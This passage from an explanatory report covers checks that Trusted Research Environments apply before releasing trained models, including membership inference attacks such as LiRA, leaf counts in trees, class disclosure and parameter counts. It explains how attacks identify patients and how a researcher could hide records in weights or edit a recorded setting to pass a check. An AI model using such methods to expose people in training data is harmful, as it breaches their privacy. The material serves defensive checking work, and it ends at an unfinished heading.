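The same comparison models are used for every record in the pool. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most of their experiments and found little benefit beyond 64. They also describe a version that needs less computation, offline LiRA, which uses only models trained without the record and calculates how unusual the released model's confidence would be among them. For the woman, the probability that a model trained without her record would be this confident is about 1 in 20,000.

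An outsider needs data to train the comparison models, but it doesn't have to be the TRE's own. In an experiment on a larger image collection, the attack worked just as well when the comparison models and the released model had no training images in common. It was weaker when the comparison models' images came from a different source. A TRE that runs LiRA itself has the ideal data and knows which records were in the training set, so it can count how many of the attack's guesses are right.

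### Why average scores mislead

Suppose a clinic trains a model on 10,000 patients, and an attacker has a list of those patients mixed with 10,000 other people. For 20 of the patients, the model's behaviour is so distinctive that the attacker identifies them with near certainty. For the remaining 19,980 people, the attacker can do no better than guess at random, and gets 9,990 right. The attacker is therefore right about 10,010 of the 20,000 people, or 50.05 per cent. A second attacker with a 50.05 per cent chance of being right about each person has the same average accuracy but cannot reliably identify anyone. Carlini and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure of privacy.

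They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. This is the share of training records an attack identifies when it is allowed almost no false accusations. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the clinic's attacker may wrongly accuse 10 of the 10,000 outsiders. The attacker names the 20 distinctive patients, then picks names at random until 10 are wrong, which adds about 10 correct ones. The attack therefore identifies 30 of 10,000 patients, a true positive rate of 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The rate still looks small, so a checker should also consider how many people it represents.

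This measure can reverse the ranking of attacks. Carlini and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10 models:

| Attack | Average accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An earlier attack aimed only at outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on outliers has the worst average result of the three, but unlike the low-error attack, it identifies some training images with few mistakes. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* that traditional checking of tables considers the risk of each cell, whereas research on machine learning privacy has often reported averages. In a table, an average of 50 people per cell would not justify releasing a cell that contains one person.

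Small datasets make low false positive rates hard to measure. If a TRE has only 500 records that were not used for training, 0.1 per cent of them is half a record. Preen and Smith propose a significance test, which calculates the probability that random picks would find as many training records before making the permitted number of mistakes. In the clinic, 20 random picks would all be training records about once in a million attempts.

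A true positive rate at a low false positive rate is usually an average over records. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, cite an experiment in which the average was 4 per cent but the rate for a single record reached 99.9 per cent. An attacker would detect that record in almost every model trained on it, and would wrongly report it in only one in a thousand models trained without it.

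### Overfitting and rare records

Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference, because an attacker can use a model's lower errors on training data to guess better than chance who was in that data. They also proved that overfitting is not necessary, by constructing a training method that deliberately encodes who was in the training data while keeping the model's accuracy on new cases almost the same. A TRE therefore could not use a check for overfitting to rule out that a researcher had hidden data in a model.

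Models can also leak by accident without overfitting. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, attacked models that did about as well on new cases as on their training data. In a cancer dataset, they picked out five patients as likely to be vulnerable. They could infer these patients' presence in only 3.2 per cent of the models, but about 89 per cent of those inferences were correct. A TRE that tested one such model would probably find nothing, but a different training run on similar data might expose someone.

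Carlini and colleagues found that some image models were 100 times more vulnerable to attack than others with the same gap between training and test accuracy. Accuracy is a crude measure because it ignores the model's confidence. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained a CIFAR-10 model that was right on 99.9 per cent of its training images and 93.6 per cent of new ones. Its average loss, an error measure that reflects confidence, was 71 times higher on the new images. Standard methods against overfitting reduced this ratio to 1.9. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the share of training images that the LiRA attack correctly identified fell from 10.3 to 2.7 per cent. When they also started from a model already trained on other images, this share fell to 0.5 per cent and accuracy on new images rose to 97 per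 cent. The loss ratio is therefore a useful warning sign that a checker can calculate without running an attack, although like any average it can miss single records.

Rare records are the most exposed to memorisation, which Feldman attributes to the demands of accurate prediction. Suppose only one patient in the data has a particular disorder. She may belong to a small group that will include future patients, she may be a one-off, or her outcome may have been recorded wrongly. Nothing in the data distinguishes these cases. A training method that ignores her outcome will do worse on any future patients like her, so a method that aims for the best predictions has to fit all such records, including the one-offs and errors. In a calculation with 50,000 records from a population with many rare types, about 17 per cent of the records were the only one of their type. A method that did not fit them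 fell about seven percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy.

The improvement Jebreel and Sánchez found suggests that this trade-off is not fixed. One possible reason is that if a model has already been trained on many other images, fewer of the new ones will be unlike any it was trained on before. A hospital may have no equivalent public dataset for this earlier training.

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by adding 1,000 unusual images to the CIFAR-10 training data. Images from a different collection were easier to detect than typical ones, and deliberately mislabelled images were the easiest. Long and colleagues stress that a record's influence on the model has to be unique to give the record away. If several possible records would have changed the model in the same way, an attacker cannot tell which of them was in the data. In a dataset of personal incomes,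 they also detected one person's record from the model's predictions for other, related records, although querying the record directly had failed. A filter that blocks queries matching a record's exact details might therefore not protect it.

### Cheaper attacks and how far to trust them

LiRA is slow on large models. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) reports that a full run on CIFAR-10 with 256 comparison models takes about six days on one A100, a processor widely used for AI. A TRE can train 100 small decision trees in minutes, so running time matters mainly for neural networks. The same paper proposes using information about the released model to train the comparison models, instead of training them independently, so that they match its behaviour more closely.

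Other methods need fewer comparison models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes RMIA, which also compares the target record with many other records from the population and approaches LiRA's strength with only a few models. Trajectory-MIA, one of the attacks covered in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), uses a single comparison model and trains further models to imitate it and the released model. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude from earlier comparisons that newer methods such as RMIA do better than LiRA when computing power is limited, but not when the attacker can train more than 128 comparison models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the main benchmark.

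Attacks that need less computation can also miss a leak. On the CIFAR-10 model with the strongest protection against overfitting, Jebreel and Sánchez found that offline LiRA did no better than chance at 0.1 per cent false positives, while the full version identified five times as many training images as chance would. Smith and colleagues instead give the attack more information than any outsider would have. Their free package of attacks for TREs, SACRO-ML, includes LiRA and a worst-case test that trains an attack directly on the released model's outputs, using the TRE's knowledge of which records were in the training data. This test is meant to estimate an upper limit on the risk from attacks that do not exist yet.

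LiRA can also exaggerate the risk. Jälkö and colleagues show that comparison models vary too little when their training data all comes from one limited pool, as it normally would in a TRE. If each model is trained on half the pool, the calculated variance can be about half what it should be. In the woman's case, doubling the variance would reduce the ratio from 2,000 to about 45, which is still evidence that she was in the data, but much weaker. Jälkö and colleagues propose a correction that needs no extra training.

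The attack is better at rating a model than at identifying the people it exposes. Jebreel and Sánchez ran the whole procedure 12 times, changing only the random choices. At a very strict false positive rate, the attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of all images from most to least exposed was much more stable. Chance in training partly determines which records a model memorises, so some of the disagreement between runs reflects real differences between models. Wang and Baracaldo (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, found similar disagreement between different attacks and recommend combining several. A TRE should not assume that removing the flagged patients and retraining would make the new model safe.

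The probability that a flagged person was in the training data also depends on the proportion of candidates who were. Suppose an attack performs as LiRA did on CIFAR-10, with 8.4 per cent true positives at 0.1 per cent false positives, and is used to test 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. It flags 84 of the 1,000 and 99 of the others, so more than half of the people it flags were not in the data. If half of the candidates had been in the data, nearly 99 per cent of the flags would have been correct. An attacker who already has good reason to think that a colleague attended a particular clinic is closer to the second case.

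### What membership reveals

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argue that membership inference is a weak threat and that relying on it leads developers to adopt protections that make models less useful. Their main argument is that an attacker learns little from it. If the training data are only a sample of a population, someone outside the sample may share the details the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being in it. If the data cover the whole population, everyone already knows that the target is included.

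They also set conditions for a serious attack. It must work on an accurate model that is not overfitted, and it must take less computation than training the model did. When 10 per cent of the candidates were in the training data, at least 95 per cent of those the attack identifies as training data must be correct. They conclude that existing attacks do not meet all these conditions in realistic settings.

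The condition on cost does little to protect small models, since an attacker can easily train a decision tree 100 times. Under the condition on precision, a false claim that someone is in the data counts as harmless to privacy, but TRE staff also want to prevent such mistaken beliefs. A patient can lose her job if her employer wrongly concludes that she attended an addiction clinic.

Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership in a dataset is sensitive when it reveals a diagnosis, as it does if everyone in the data has HIV or cancer or is in addiction treatment. Long and colleagues describe a precedent in genetics, where researchers showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a person had taken part in a study, provided that the attacker had the person's genome. The US National Institutes of Health then removed such statistics from its public websites.

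Jebreel and colleagues say that an attacker can be certain of a hidden attribute only if the data cover the whole population, all records that match the known details share the same value for that attribute, and the attacker could plausibly know those details. None of the public datasets they reviewed covers a whole population, but a TRE may hold one that does, such as a regional database of hospital admissions. Everyone would know that the 34-year-old woman was in it, and a colleague could know her age and diagnoses. The colleague would learn nothing new from membership inference, but could still learn of her readmission from the model's prediction. For a model trained on such a database, how much the prediction changes when her record is left out is a better guide to the harm than whether an attacker can tell that she was in the data.

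## Minimum counts: finding the "cells" inside a trained model

Applying a minimum count requires a list of the people behind each published figure, which is easy to find for a decision tree. The training program splits the records by one variable after another, such as age and then diagnosis, until each record is in one of several final groups, called leaves. Each record belongs to exactly one leaf, just as each person in a simple table belongs to exactly one cell. The tree's prediction for a new patient is the proportion of training patients in the matching leaf who had the outcome.

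Friedman, Wolff and Schuster, in *Providing k-Anonymity in Data Mining*, use the example of an imaginary mortgage company that wants to publish a tree predicting which clients will repay. The tree splits 12 past clients into four leaves of three, dividing the men by age and the women by marital status. They rewrote it as a table with one row per client and an asterisk wherever the tree ignores a variable, such as marital status for men. Anyone could rebuild the tree from this table, so if the table is safe to release, the tree is too. They consider the table safe if it is k-anonymous, meaning that an outsider can never link a person to fewer than k rows. For a tree, this means a minimum count of k in each leaf.

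Suppose a hospital trains a tree on 200 patients to predict readmission within a year, and the tree has leaves of 60, 50, 40, 30, 14 and 6 patients. Under the "rule of 10" in ABS's *DataLab Safe Researcher Training* (2026), which covers the secure facility of Australia's national statistics office, the leaf of 6 would fail and the other five would pass. As with tables, the result depends on the TRE. HIC's *Introduction*, a guide for users of a TRE in Dundee, sets the minimum at 5, so all six leaves would pass there.

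A researcher can combine a small leaf with a larger one, just as they can combine small categories in a table, by removing the split that created the small leaf. If that split separated the 6 patients, of whom 3 were readmitted, from the leaf of 50, of whom 10 were readmitted, the combined leaf has 56 patients and predicts a 23 per cent chance of readmission for each of them.

### Class disclosure in a leaf

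In the mortgage company's tree, all three married women were bad risks. Their leaf meets a minimum count of three, but anyone who knows that a particular married woman was a client can tell that she was a bad risk. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that k-anonymity does not prevent this.

SACRO-ML's *Source code for sacroml.attacks.structural_attack* includes a check for class disclosure. It multiplies the predicted probability of each outcome by the number of people in the group, and raises a flag if any result is below the TRE's minimum count, which it reads from the TRE's ACRO settings. A second flag applies the same test but ignores zeros. With invented predictions for the six leaves, the results are as follows:

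| Patients in leaf | Predicted readmission | Readmitted / not | Minimum count | Class check | Class check, ignoring zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 18 / 42 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 50 | 20% | 10 / 40 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 40 | 95% | 38 / 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 30 | 100% | 30 / 0 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 14 | 50% | 7 / 7 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 6 | 50% | 3 / 3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

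The leaf of 30 is the clearest case of class disclosure, because anyone who can place a patient in it learns for certain that the patient was readmitted. Yet it passes the version that ignores zeros, while the leaf of 40, which leaves a little doubt, fails both versions. A checker who uses only the version that ignores zeros will miss the worse leaf. Ignoring zeros makes sense only if someone has established that they are harmless. Smith and colleagues think people should make that judgement, because software cannot easily do it. In a tree, the checker can read the splits that lead to the leaf and judge whether the result would surprise anyone.

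When there are two possible outcomes, the check requires each leaf to contain at least 10 people with each outcome, so the leaf of 14 would fail whatever its prediction. A leaf of 40 passes only if it predicts a risk from 25 to 75 per cent, and a leaf that predicts a 1 per cent risk needs at least 1,000 people. A tree is useful when it separates high risks from low ones, so many useful trees will fail the check.

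Preen and Smith describe a more lenient version in their article, in which a model fails if it gives any outcome a probability below the minimum count divided by the number of training records. For the 200 patients, the limit is 10 ÷ 200, or 5 per cent. The leaf of 30 still fails, because it gives a zero probability of avoiding readmission. The leaf of 40 passes, because its 5 per cent equals the limit. The leaves of 14 and 6 also pass. With 10,000 training records, the limit would be 0.1 per cent, and only predictions of near certainty would fail. A TRE that adopts a class disclosure check therefore has to specify which version it means.

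Multiplying the prediction by the size of the leaf gives a true headcount only if the prediction is an unweighted proportion. Researchers often give a rare outcome extra weight in training so that the common outcome does not dominate the model. Suppose 5 of the 50 patients in a leaf were readmitted, and each of those 5 is given nine times the weight of the other patients. The weighted totals are 45 and 45, so the tree predicts 50 per cent. Multiplying this by 50 gives 25 patients with each outcome, so the leaf passes the check although only 5 were readmitted. A TRE can avoid this error by counting the outcomes in the training data directly.

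### Setting a minimum leaf size before training

A researcher can prevent small leaves by setting a minimum leaf size before training. The training program then rejects any split that would create a leaf with fewer people than the minimum.

*Safe Decision Tree Notebook*, a tutorial for SACRO-ML (then called AI-SDC), demonstrates the effect on a standard dataset of 150 flowers. It adds one invented flower in a category of its own, with measurements of 7, 2, 4.5 and 1. A tree with no effective minimum gives this flower its own leaf. The cut-offs leading to the leaf reveal that the first measurement is above 6.95, the second at most 2.6, the third at most 4.95, and the fourth between 0.8 and 1.65. With a minimum leaf size of five, the leaf disappears, and the tree's accuracy on the training records falls from 100 to 97 per cent. The invented values were adjusted until the tree used all four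 measurements, so the example shows only that such a leak is possible.

The cut-offs can reveal a little even when every leaf is large. A researcher usually chooses the age bands in a table, but the training program calculates a tree's cut-offs from the data, normally as the midpoint between two neighbouring values. An income cut-off of £83,417.50 would therefore be the average of two people's incomes. Rounding the cut-offs before release would remove most of this detail.

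SACRO-ML's training tools recommend a minimum leaf size of at least five, but its structural check uses ACRO's default minimum of 10. A researcher who follows that recommendation can therefore produce a tree that fails the structural check. The recorded setting is also weak evidence, because someone can edit it after training. In one tutorial example, a researcher trains a tree with a minimum of one and then changes the recorded value to five. The first check reports that the settings are within the recommended range, but a second compares them with the settings used in training, detects the change and recommends refusing release. A TRE that has the training data can also run every record through the tree and count the people in each leaf.

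Imposing the minimum during training usually preserves more accuracy than anonymising the data first. To make its data 2-anonymous by deleting whole columns, the mortgage company would have to delete either gender or every other variable. Without gender, every group of clients would be an even mixture of good and bad risks. The tree with leaves of three keeps gender, and its majority predictions are right for 10 of the 12 clients. *k-Anonymous Decision Tree Induction*, by Friedman, Schuster and Wolff, also reports better accuracy from building the anonymity requirement into training.

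A minimum leaf size of 10 does not guarantee a low risk of membership inference. Preen and Smith derived rules for recognising the riskiest fifth of training settings, as measured by the LiRA attack. One of these rules flags a tree with a minimum of 10 if the tree is allowed to grow more than seven levels deep and the program searches all the variables for the best split at each node. None of the rules for single trees flags a minimum of 20, the largest Preen and Smith tried.

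### Why a neural network weight has no contributors

A neural network has no leaves to count. During training, the program runs some records through the network, measures the errors in the predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. It repeats this many times over the whole dataset, so almost every record changes almost every weight. The size of each change also depends on the current weights, which earlier records have already changed, so a checker cannot divide a finished weight of 0.37 into one share per patient. If the checker counted contributors anyway, each weight in a network trained on 10,000 patients would have about 10,000 contributors. Every weight would pass the minimum count, even if the network had memorised hundreds of the patients' records.

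SACRO-ML's code therefore groups records by leaf only for a single decision tree. For any other model, it puts two training records in the same group if the model gives them identical predicted probabilities, then applies the same tests to these groups. Friedman and colleagues had defined groups similarly, treating two records as equivalent if a model gives both the same output.

The two methods can disagree even about a tree. The leaves with 14 and 6 patients both predict 50 per cent, so grouping by prediction would combine them into a group of 20, with 10 patients readmitted and 10 not. This group passes the minimum count and both class checks. That might be reasonable if outsiders could only query the tree, since both leaves would give them the same answer. But a person with the model file can see the two leaves separately, so a release request should be checked using the count by leaf.

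Grouping patients by prediction is usually not useful for a neural network. If the inputs include exact ages, blood pressures and laboratory results, almost every patient gets a different prediction, such as 0.2318467 for one and 0.2318502 for the next, and so forms a group of one. The network then fails the minimum count whether or not it has memorised anyone's record.

Logistic regression would fail for the same reason. A model with only three coefficients, one of them for blood pressure measured to several decimal places, can give every patient a different probability. Yet TREs routinely release such coefficients. The result depends mainly on how detailed the inputs are. A network whose only inputs are two sexes, five age bands and three regions can make at most 30 different predictions, so its groups resemble the cells of a table and might all be large.

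### How rounding changes the result

Preen and Smith suggest a more flexible version for complex models, which counts the other training records that get the same output "to some precision". Somebody then has to choose the precision. Suppose a network's predictions for its training patients are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Training patients | Predictions rounded to | Most groups | Smallest groups | Minimum count of 10 |
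|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | No rounding | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| 200 | Two decimal places | 2 | 1 | Fail |
| 200 | One decimal place | 20 | 10 | Pass |
| 2,000 | Two decimal places | 20 | 10 | Pass |

The smallest groups are at the ends of the scale, because half as many predictions round to 0 or to 1 as to each value in between. The first three rows describe the same network with the same weights, and the result changes from fail to pass only because the checker rounds the predictions differently. The recipient of the file could still calculate every prediction without rounding.

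A model can also pass the check when it has memorised a record. After rounding to one decimal place, the 34-year-old woman whose readmission the hospital's model memorised might be in a group of 20 patients with a prediction of 0.9. In a leaf, a group of that size would protect her to some extent, because its members share a description and a colleague who knew her details could not distinguish her from the others. Here the other 19 share only her prediction, and might be elderly men with heart failure. The colleague can still enter her exact details, change her age by a year and see the prediction drop sharply. The argument from the mortgage company's tree no longer applies, because nobody could rebuild a network from a list of its groups.

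Rounding can even help the worst models pass the minimum count. If an overtrained network predicts a probability above 0.999 for every training patient who was readmitted and below 0.001 for everyone else, rounding to two decimal places leaves two large groups. The network passes because it fits its training data so closely. It would then fail the class check that includes zeros but pass the one that ignores them.

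The documentation for these checks, SACRO-ML's *Structural Attack*, lists only tree-based models as supported. The published code can also count the parameters of one simple kind of neural network. Version 2.0.1 of SACRO-ML, released in September 2026, broadly supports classification models from two common Python packages, scikit-learn and PyTorch, so a TRE can use it to attack many kinds of neural network. However, the documentation gives the TRE no basis for relying on the structural checks for those networks.

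### Forests of trees

A random forest trains many trees, usually each on a different random sample of the records, and averages their predictions. An output checker can count the records in each leaf, but checking leaves one at a time can miss a disclosure.

For example, a forest might have two trees, both trained on all 200 patients. The first tree splits them by age into leaves of 20 patients under 35 and 180 older ones. The second tree first separates the 15 patients with a metabolic disorder, then splits the other 185 at the same age into leaves of 19 and 166. All five leaves pass a minimum of 10. But the only difference between the leaf of 20 and the leaf of 19 is the 34-year-old woman, who has the disorder. If the file gives the size and readmission rate of each leaf, as scikit-learn files do, a reader can work out that 8 of the 20 patients and 7 of the 19 were readmitted, so the woman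 must have been readmitted.

This is the same subtraction that exposed one rural resident in Ritchie's pair of tables. Random sampling makes the subtraction harder, because leaves in different trees then count different people. The risk also arises if a TRE releases two single trees a year apart. Preen and Smith warn that TREs may release many models trained on the same data, and compare the risk to differencing.

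Grouping patients by prediction would flag the two-tree forest, because the woman is the only patient with her combination of leaves and the only one with a prediction of exactly 40 per cent. But in a forest of 100 trees, nearly every patient may have a unique combination, so the check rejects almost any such forest, as it does almost any neural network.

Grouping patients by prediction can also miss small groups. Suppose every tree in a forest uses all the records and keeps splitting until each leaf contains only patients with the same outcome. Many leaves will hold a single patient. Each tree then correctly predicts 0 or 100 per cent for every training patient, so the average across the forest is also exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Grouping by prediction finds two large groups, and the forest passes the minimum count. Counting the patients in each leaf of each tree would reveal the groups of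 one, so a TRE needs both counts for a forest.

Raising the minimum leaf size protects forests less than single trees. One of Preen and Smith's rules classifies a forest as high-risk if it has more than 35 trees, allows more than three levels of splits and considers only some of the variables at each split. The rule does not depend on the minimum leaf size, although they tested sizes up to 20.

XGBoost, a popular program that builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, has no direct setting for leaf size. Its nearest equivalent is the minimum child weight. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is a lower limit on the sum of p × (1 − p) over the records in a leaf, where p is the current predicted probability for each record. No record can add more than 0.25, so the default of 1 guarantees only four people in a leaf, and a researcher would need 2.5 to guarantee 10.

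### Models that store records

If a model contains actual training records, each stored record is in effect a cell of one, so a checker can reject the model under a minimum count without any calculation. But the same model could pass if the checker grouped patients by prediction. For example, a nearest-neighbour model that averages the yes-or-no outcomes of the five most similar patients can make only six predictions: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. With 200 training patients, the groups would average about 33 patients, and all six could easily exceed a minimum of 10 even though the file contained all 200 records.

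The checker therefore has to identify the type of model first. According to SACRO-ML's *Introduction*, its simulated attacks are not meant for models that contain training data. These include nearest-neighbour models, support vector machines, Gaussian processes and other methods that make predictions by comparing a new case with stored ones. Under guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, summarised in SCL's *AI and Data Protection*, anyone who stores or uses the personal data inside a nearest-neighbour model or support vector machine is processing personal data.

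A researcher can sometimes export a support vector machine without the records stored in it. If the model separates two groups with a straight boundary, one coefficient per variable and a constant describe that boundary, so the researcher can export only those numbers. A curved boundary usually depends on the stored records, so Smith and colleagues provide a version that uses differential privacy, which guarantees a limit on how much any one record can change the trained model.

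## Degrees of freedom: comparing parameters with records

The rule for regressions uses only the number of records and the number of fitted parameters. A checker can find both for almost any model, including a neural network, which has no table cells to count.

The rule guards against an exact fit. Suppose a researcher uses three patients to fit a regression that predicts length of stay from age and number of diagnoses. The patients are 30, 50 and 80 years old, have one, two and two diagnoses, and stayed for 5, 8 and 11 days. The regression has three parameters, a constant and one coefficient for each variable. Each patient supplies one equation, and three equations with three unknowns normally have a single solution, which here is

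days = 1 + 0.1 × age + 1 × diagnoses

This equation gives all three stays exactly, so anyone who knows that the 80-year-old had two diagnoses can work out the 11 days. If we add a fourth patient, aged 60 with three diagnoses, who stayed for 30 days, the equation predicts 10 days for that patient, and no other choice of three parameters fits all four patients. The regression can no longer match every stay, so its predictions no longer reveal the exact stays. With more parameters than records, an exact fit is possible again, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that infinitely many parameter settings then achieve it.

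Preen and Smith carry the rule over to machine learning by requiring at least 10 more records than trainable parameters.

### Counting the parameters

SACRO-ML counts two parameters for each split in a decision tree, one for the choice of variable and one for the cut-off. For each leaf, it counts one fewer parameter than there are possible outcomes, because the last probability follows from the others. A tree that always splits in two has one fewer split than it has leaves. For a forest, the program adds up the counts for all the trees. For a simple neural network, it counts every connection weight, plus one constant for each hidden unit and each output.

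| Model | Parameters | Records needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 20 leaves, two outcomes | 2 × 19 + 20 = 58 | 68 | Passes with 200 records |
| Forest of 100 such trees | 100 × 58 = 5,800 | 5,810 | Fails with 5,000 records |
| Network with 50 inputs, 100 hidden units, one output | 50 × 100 + 100 + 100 + 1 = 5,201 | 5,211 | Fails with 5,000 records |

For a single tree with two outcomes, the degrees-of-freedom check adds nothing to a minimum count of 10. With 200 patients, the minimum count allows at most 20 leaves of 10 patients each. This is the tree in the table, and it has 142 more records than parameters. The degrees-of-freedom check alone would allow 64 leaves, or about three patients per leaf.

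A more serious gap is that SACRO-ML's code, as documented in October 2025, can count parameters only for single trees, three ways of combining trees, and one type of neural network. It gives any other model a count of zero, so a nearest-neighbour model, whose file contains the patients' records, passes the check if it has at least 10 records. Version 1.4.0 extended the structural checks and the support for PyTorch, so results may depend on the version. A TRE can test its own copy on a model whose parameters somebody has counted by hand.

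### Failing without memorising

A network with a million weights would need 1,000,010 patients to pass the check. Modern networks usually have more parameters than training records, so nearly all of them fail, and a checker cannot use the result to identify which ones have memorised anything.

The network in the table has 5,201 parameters even before training, when its weights are random and hold no information about any patient. With 5,000 patients, it fails the check before training, after one pass through the data and after a thousand passes. A forest of 100 identical copies of the 20-leaf tree makes the same predictions as the single tree, but needs 5,810 records to pass, while the single tree needs 68.

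Common methods for limiting memorisation also leave the number of parameters unchanged. With early stopping, the researcher ends training when predictions for held-back records stop improving, before the network fits the peculiarities of individual patients. Weight decay penalises large weights, which discourages the abrupt changes in prediction that a network needs to single out one patient. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) warns that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity for non-linear models like these.

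Experiments on prediction error support that warning. As researchers add parameters to a model, its error on new cases may fall, rise, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) re-examines examples in which researchers added parameters first in one way and then in another, such as by growing larger trees and then adding more trees. After the switch, the raw parameter count kept growing, but the effective number of parameters never rose.

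### Effective degrees of freedom

Statisticians can measure how closely a model has adapted to its data instead of counting its parameters. In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) do this for small networks that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They change one patient's recorded outcome, retrain the network and see how far the prediction for that patient moves. The model's effective degrees of freedom is the sum of these movements over all patients. For example, if changing a patient's outcome from no to yes raises the predicted probability of yes from 20 to 50 per cent, that patient adds 0.3 to the sum.

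A model that predicts the overall average for everyone has 1 degree of freedom, because each of the n patients contributes 1/n to the average and these contributions add up to 1. An ordinary linear regression has as many degrees of freedom as parameters. A model that reproduces every recorded outcome has n degrees of freedom.

Zhou and Landsittel trained networks on 200 records with random outcomes, so there was nothing to learn except the overall rate. Some of their results are below, for weak weight decay (0.01) and stronger weight decay (0.1):

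| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Effective, weak decay | Effective, stronger decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes-or-no | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 continuous | 10 | 41 | 39 | 6.6 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36 | 27 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178 | 116 |

Four networks in the table have 41 parameters each. Three of them have between 2.7 and 7 effective degrees of freedom, and the fourth has 39. A network with two yes-or-no inputs can make at most four different predictions, however many weights it has.

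The last row is more worrying for a checker because the network passes easily even though, at weak decay, it has memorised most of the outcomes. It passes because it has 101 parameters and 200 records, which is 99 more records than parameters. Yet its effective value at weak decay is 178 out of a possible 200, so changing one patient's outcome moves the prediction for that patient by 89 percentage points on average. The effective value can exceed the parameter count because a coefficient in a regression only multiplies a fixed input, whereas the weights in a network also determine which combinations of inputs each hidden unit responds to.

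Replacing the raw parameter count with the effective one would not fix the rule, because the network would still have 22 more records than effective parameters, above the required margin of 10. A fixed margin of 10 is a weak safeguard for any large model. Even a linear regression with 4,990 parameters and 5,000 records would pass while fitting its data almost exactly. The margin works for ordinary regressions because researchers hardly ever run one with nearly as many parameters as records.

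The effective count also takes a lot of computing. For the results in the table, Zhou and Landsittel changed a tenth of the outcomes at a time, retraining after each change, until they had changed every outcome once. They repeated this 100 times, so one estimate took 1,000 training runs, at least ten times as many as a typical LiRA attack needs.

An ordinary test on held-back records may reveal such wholesale memorisation anyway. Zhou and Landsittel trained a network with ten hidden units to predict low birth weight in a real dataset of 189 births. With all eight candidate inputs and weak decay, the network's effective value was about 125, and it predicted held-back births much worse than a model that ignored every input. With the best two inputs, its effective value was 9 and it predicted better than that baseline.

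A model can pass this check on either the raw or the effective count and still expose a single unusual patient, because both counts are totals for the whole model. Suppose that 19 leaves of the 20-leaf tree share 199 patients and the last leaf holds only the 34-year-old woman with the metabolic disorder. The tree still has 142 more records than parameters. A linear regression on 1,000 patients with 11 parameters has 989 more records than parameters, but if one of those parameters is a coefficient for a disorder that only she has, the regression fits her outcome exactly. In Preen and Smith's experiment with tree-based models, passing this check was also poor evidence of safety.

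### How much a parameter can store

The parameter count also becomes more meaningful if we know how much information each parameter can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks on sequences of 64 tokens (the units of text a language model processes), each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704. Since random sequences have no patterns to learn, a network can predict them better than chance only by storing them. For example, if a trained network's predictions allow a sequence to be written in 300 bits, the network has stored the other 404.

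As Morris and colleagues increased the number of training sequences, the total information stored in the model rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The 5,201 parameters of the network in the first table could store about 18,700 bits at 3.6 bits each. The yes-or-no outcomes of 5,000 patients contain at most 5,000 bits, so the network would have room for all of them. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 bits per parameter in another family of transformers, trained on random labels. At that rate the network could store about 4,100 bits, which might not be enough for all the outcomes. A checker would need a figure for the particular type of model and training, and neither of these figures comes from a small network trained on patient data.

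Even a reliable figure would only limit the total amount of information a model could have memorised. It could rule out that ordinary training had copied a large database into a small model, but not that the model had memorised the woman's readmission, which is a single bit and would fit in any useful model. The limit also doesn't apply to a researcher who deliberately hides records in the digits of the weights. A 32-bit weight can hold up to 32 bits, about nine times what Morris and colleagues found that training stores per weight.

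Capacity is more informative when compared with the amount of training data. Morris and colleagues used results from their smaller models to predict how well a simple low-error attack would work on a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. They scored the attack on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training sequences | Capacity per sequence, at 3.6 bits per parameter | Predicted score | Observed score |
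|---|---|---|---|
| 171 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 77 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 19 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.96 |

This supports the idea behind the degrees-of-freedom rule, that a model is more exposed when it has a lot of capacity per record. It could help a TRE decide which models to attack first. It cannot show that a model is safe, because the scores describe typical sequences and this kind of attack misses unusual records.

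### Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights

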